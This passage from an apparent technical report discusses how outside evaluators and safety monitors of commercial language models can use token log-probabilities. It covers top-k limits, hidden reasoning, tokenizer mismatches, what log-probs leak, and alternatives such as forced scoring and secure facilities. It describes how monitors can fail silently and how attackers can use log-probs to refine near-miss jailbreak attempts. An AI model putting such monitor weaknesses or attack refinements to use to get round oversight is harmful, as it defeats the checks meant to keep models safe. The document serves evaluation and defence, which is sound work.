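An evaluator can switch off reasoning to get log-probs from GPT-6 Luna, but most of them will then come from a system that behaves differently from the one customers use. A model without its chain of thought may refuse different requests and make different mistakes. The results are directly useful only for applications that also run the model without reasoning.

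Errors can also arise when an API ignores a request for log-probs without a warning, as xAI's and Anthropic's do. The program keeps running but receives no values. If a monitor then adds up the empty list, the total is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 1, so it records perfect confidence for every reply. A monitor should treat a missing value as a fault and raise an alarm.

### What a list of twenty leaves out

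Top-k log-probs are more informative about likely tokens than unlikely ones. Suppose the 20 listed tokens have a combined probability of 0.98 and the least likely of them has a probability of 0.001. Any unlisted token could then have a probability anywhere from 0 to 0.001. This uncertainty matters little for a classifier that chooses between two labels, but it matters for a harmful opening, because a million requests could produce anywhere from zero to 1,000 replies that begin with the missing token.

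Entropy also becomes uncertain. In this example, the missing 0.02 could consist of 20 tokens at 0.001 each, which would add 0.14 to the entropy, or it could be spread evenly over the rest of a 200,000-token vocabulary, which would add 0.32. The difference of 0.18 is about half of 0.37, the smallest gap that Shen and colleagues found between the average entropies of safe and harmful replies. The average error over a whole reply would usually be smaller, because many positions have almost no probability outside the top 20.

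Several monitors in earlier sections need more than a top-20 list contains. ProbGuard reads 50 tokens at each step, and Park and colleagues' margin needs the log-probabilities of particular words, however unlikely they are. Aranguri's logit monitor and the tests for memorised text use forced scoring, which scores the tokens of a supplied text. A list of alternatives to the tokens the model wrote can't replace those scores, because the supplied text soon departs from anything the model would have written.

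When a sampled token falls outside the list, OpenAI's chat interface returns −9999 instead of the token's log-prob. One of these placeholders in a 500-token reply lowers the average log-prob by about 20, as if every token had become about 500 million times less likely. Software that computes averages must remove the placeholders first, and it should count them, because an unusual number of improbable tokens may be a warning sign.

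### Hidden reasoning and different tokenizers

The probability of an answer depends on the chain of thought before it, which several providers don't show. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, developers can request log-probabilities for the text of a message, but the API returns reasoning tokens only in encrypted form. Anthropic's API can return a summary of the reasoning. DeepSeek returns the chain of thought itself, and xAI's interface has a field for it.

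If a provider returned log-probs for the answer but hid the reasoning, an evaluator might learn that the token "delete" had a probability of 0.99 but be unable to tell whether the decision came from the user's request or from a mistake in the hidden reasoning. A summary of the reasoning doesn't solve this. The model never read the summary before it answered, so forced scoring with the summary in place of the original reasoning would measure the token's probability in a different context from the one the model answered in.

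Log-probabilities are also hard to compare between models, because each model family divides text into tokens differently. One model may treat "unsafe" as a single token, while another splits it into "un" and "safe". If the second model gives "un" a probability of 0.4 and then gives "safe" a probability of 0.5, the whole word has a probability of 0.2, but a monitor that looks only for the token "unsafe" will miss it.

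Averages per token have the same weakness. Suppose two models both give a 60-character sentence a total log-prob of −12. If the first splits it into 10 tokens and the second into 15, the averages are −1.2 and −0.8, and the second model looks more confident even though both give the sentence the same probability. Dividing by the number of characters gives −0.2 for both. Evaluators who compare models should therefore ask for the exact text of each token along with its log-prob, so that they can total the log-probs over the same stretch of text.

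### What log-probabilities give away

The commercial worry is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one. The new model learns more from each reply if its training data also includes the probabilities of tokens the sampler didn't draw. But competitors can also train on the text alone, so withholding log-probabilities makes imitation more expensive without preventing it.

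Log-probs can also reveal how a provider runs its model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the number format of several commercial models from a single API call each (*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, ICLR 2026). Converting logits to log-probs shifts all the logits at a position by the same constant, and each number format can store only certain values. If one shift moves all 20 log-probs onto values that a format allows, the provider is probably using that format.

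Researchers found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, a 16-bit format that saves memory. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can store only multiples of 0.125. If a model's two highest logits lie in that range, the gap between their log-probs is also a multiple of 0.125, so the ratio of their probabilities changes in steps of about 13%. The number format is a minor secret for most providers, but it is useful to an auditor because a change of format is one of the unannounced changes that customers may want to detect.

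Logits can also reveal the network's width, which is the number of activations used to compute them. In the storage example, all 200,000 logits at a position come from 8,192 activations, so the lists of logits vary in only 8,192 independent directions. Someone who collects enough complete lists can count these directions. In 2024, a group led by Nicholas Carlini used this property to recover the widths of two small OpenAI models (1,024 and 2,048).

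Hidden instructions affect token probabilities even when the generated text doesn't reveal them. If a company's system prompt forbids its assistant to mention a rival, the rival's name will have an unusually low probability in sentences where it would normally fit. A customer who can read log-probs could notice this even if the assistant never breaks the rule. Companies that treat their prompts as trade secrets therefore have a reason to object to sharing log-probs, although log-probs could also help an auditor check whether a provider has instructed a model to favour certain products.

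The most serious safety risk of sharing log-probabilities is probably that attackers could use them. A refusal looks the same whether the harmful reply had a probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion. With log-probabilities, an attacker can see which failed attempts came closest to producing the harmful reply and improve those. The investigator models described earlier learned in the same way, from the rising probability of a harmful reply.

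### The risks that remain with vetted evaluators

Many of these objections assume that anyone with an account could read the log-probabilities. If a developer gives access only to a few organisations under contract, it knows who sent each request, can limit the total number of requests and can sue if the data reaches a competitor. Hidden instructions stop being a problem if the developer shares them with the evaluator or lets the evaluator replace them.

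A contract doesn't remove the risk of theft, though, and the damage would depend on how much data the evaluator holds. An evaluation with 100,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each covers 100 million positions. Full logits for these positions take up 40 TB. The top 20 take up 16 GB, which fits on a memory stick and would be useful for training an imitator. If the evaluator receives only the total log-prob of each reply, the data takes up 400 kB and is almost worthless for imitation.

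Limits on the number of requests help against distillation, which needs a great deal of data. They are less useful for protecting the number format, which Zhang and colleagues inferred from one call. A developer who wants to keep the format secret from a vetted evaluator has to rely on the contract or change the log-probabilities before returning them. The evaluator's record of which attack prompts nearly succeeded is also a risk because it reveals the model's weak points, so the evaluator has to protect it as carefully as the developer would.

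### What outside evaluators can ask for

Outside evaluators have mostly had to work with text. The EU's code of practice helps them less than it seems to, because its passage on logits concerns in-house evaluators. An outside organisation can cite the passage as evidence that logits matter for a proper evaluation, but it would find it harder to argue that the code entitles it to receive them.

A request for "logits" or "grey-box access" is also too vague. A developer could satisfy it by providing only the log-probability of each generated token in the final answer, which would leave the evaluator unable to run most of the tests in this field. The agreement needs to state how many alternatives the evaluator gets per position, whether the log-probabilities are raw or processed, and whether they cover the chain of thought. It also needs a separate clause for forced scoring, in which the model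 scores a text the evaluator supplies, because an API can return 20 alternatives for every generated token without supporting this.

### Sampling instead

Repeated sampling needs no special permission, but it takes more computation and the settings of new models restrict it. Suppose an evaluator wants the probability of one particular 200-token reply to a 2,000-token prompt. Forced scoring processes 2,200 tokens. Drawing 1,000 replies in separate requests processes 2.2 million tokens, and the exact wording of a long reply will almost certainly never appear. Sampling can still measure how often the model shows a behaviour that a judge can recognise, though rare behaviours require many samples, as already described.

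Anthropic allows only one reply per request through its OpenAI-compatible interface, so the evaluator has to send the prompt again for each reply. xAI lets a caller request several replies to one prompt and charges for all the tokens the model generates.

Providers have also begun to fix the sampling settings. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1 and any top-p value other than 0.99. If the refusal token has a probability of 0.992, that cut-off removes every other token, so an evaluator can never sample a reply that begins with "Sure", even if "Sure" has a probability of 0.006. Customers who use the same interface can't get that reply either, but someone who runs the model with other settings could, for example an employee of the company or someone who has stolen the weights.

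Some text-only methods for detecting changes also fail when the temperature is fixed. The border-input test from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs a temperature close to zero, so it can't run on recent Claude models. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever a GPT-6 model reasons. DeepSeek's thinking mode accepts the setting but ignores it, so the test would appear to work while sampling at whatever temperature DeepSeek had chosen.

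Many text watermarks work by slightly favouring certain tokens, which makes token frequencies in sampled text differ a little from the model's own probabilities. Anthropic's watermark may have this effect, if it works the same way. Anthropic warns that replies might not carry the watermark if a caller changes the temperature or top-p, which suggests that replies with the default settings can carry it.

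### A service that scores supplied text

A developer could offer forced scoring without returning any alternative tokens. The evaluator would send a prompt and a finished text, and the service would send back only the text's total log-prob. This is enough to test whether a model has memorised a passage, to compare the log-prob of "approve" after two loan applications, or to check for an unvoiced suspicion by scoring a sentence such as "The user might be testing". It also gives the target model's probability, one of the two needed for each importance-sampling weight. The evaluator would still need a second model that writes the harmful replies more often. This could be an open model if its replies resembled the target's closely enough.

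Such a service reveals much less than a top-20 list, but someone could still rebuild the list by scoring candidate tokens one at a time. The developer could prevent this by refusing to score texts shorter than, say, 20 tokens, but that would also block the evaluator's simplest tests, which score a single "yes" or "no". Limiting the number of requests per prompt is probably a better safeguard.

For a reasoning model, the service would have to generate the chains of thought itself. It could generate 50 hidden chains, compute the probability of the supplied answer after each, and return only the average. The evaluator would get an estimate of how likely the whole system is to give that answer, without seeing any of the reasoning.

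How much averaging an answer's probability over sampled chains of reasoning improves on counting answers in ordinary replies depends on how far each chain settles the answer. Suppose the answer "delete the files" has a probability of 0.98 after 30 of the chains and 0.02 after the other 20. The average is about 0.60, with a standard error of 0.067. Counting the answers in 50 ordinary replies would give a standard error of 0.069, so the probabilities would add almost no precision. If instead every chain left a harmful answer with a probability of 0.001, the average would show that probability, whereas 50 ordinary replies would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The first case is probably more common, because reasoning usually settles the answer.

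### Rounded values

A provider could also return less precise log-probs. Rounding them to the nearest 0.1 changes a probability by at most about 5%, which is negligible for an evaluator who wants to know whether a harmful reply has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million. Rounding makes the number format harder to infer, but it protects less against distillation because the rounded values still contain most of what a student model could learn.

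For long texts, the provider should add up the exact token log-probabilities and round only the total. If it instead rounds each of 200 token log-probabilities, the total is typically off by about 0.4, and the probability of the reply may be wrong by a factor of 1.5. An evaluator can't correct this by repeating the request, because the rounding is the same each time.

Rounding would harm change detection most. In the earlier example, an update lowered a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.88. The log-probs are −0.105 and −0.128, which both round to −0.1. Small random variation between calls could reveal the shift by pushing some readings over a rounding boundary, but only if the true value were near one. To help monitors detect changes, a provider could publish a fingerprint that changes whenever it updates the system. xAI's interface has such a field, while Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface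 leaves it empty. Unlike an independent test, a fingerprint is reliable only if the provider reports it honestly.

### Secure facilities and open weights

If a developer won't release log-probabilities, the evaluator can run its program on the developer's machines, with access to full logits, and export only the results, such as an AUROC or a count of prompts above a threshold. This also avoids transferring the 40 TB in the example above.

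The arrangement instead exposes the evaluator's test prompts to the developer. The developer could then train its next model on them, deliberately or because they end up in its logs, which would inflate later results. The evaluator could hold back part of the test set for use through the ordinary API, then check whether the two parts give similar results on measures that need only generated text. Running the program in a protected area of the processor could also hide the prompts, though both sides would have to trust the hardware.

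Evaluators don't have to negotiate for access when a model's weights are published. Anyone with suitable hardware can read every logit, although standard serving software doesn't expose them all by default. According to a reply in *Add scores output from TGI*, Hugging Face's program for running open models returns log-probs for generated tokens on request. To get log-probs for the prompt's tokens, the operator has to turn on an extra option when starting the program. The program doesn't normally return complete logits, so an evaluator who needs them has to run the model with more basic software.

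An evaluator can use an open model to develop a method or to find out how much log-probabilities improve on generated text, but the size of a risk in a closed model remains unknown until someone measures it in that model. Running a closed model's replies through an open one doesn't solve this problem, because the scores show how likely the open model was to write that text. A low score may only mean that the two models write in different styles.
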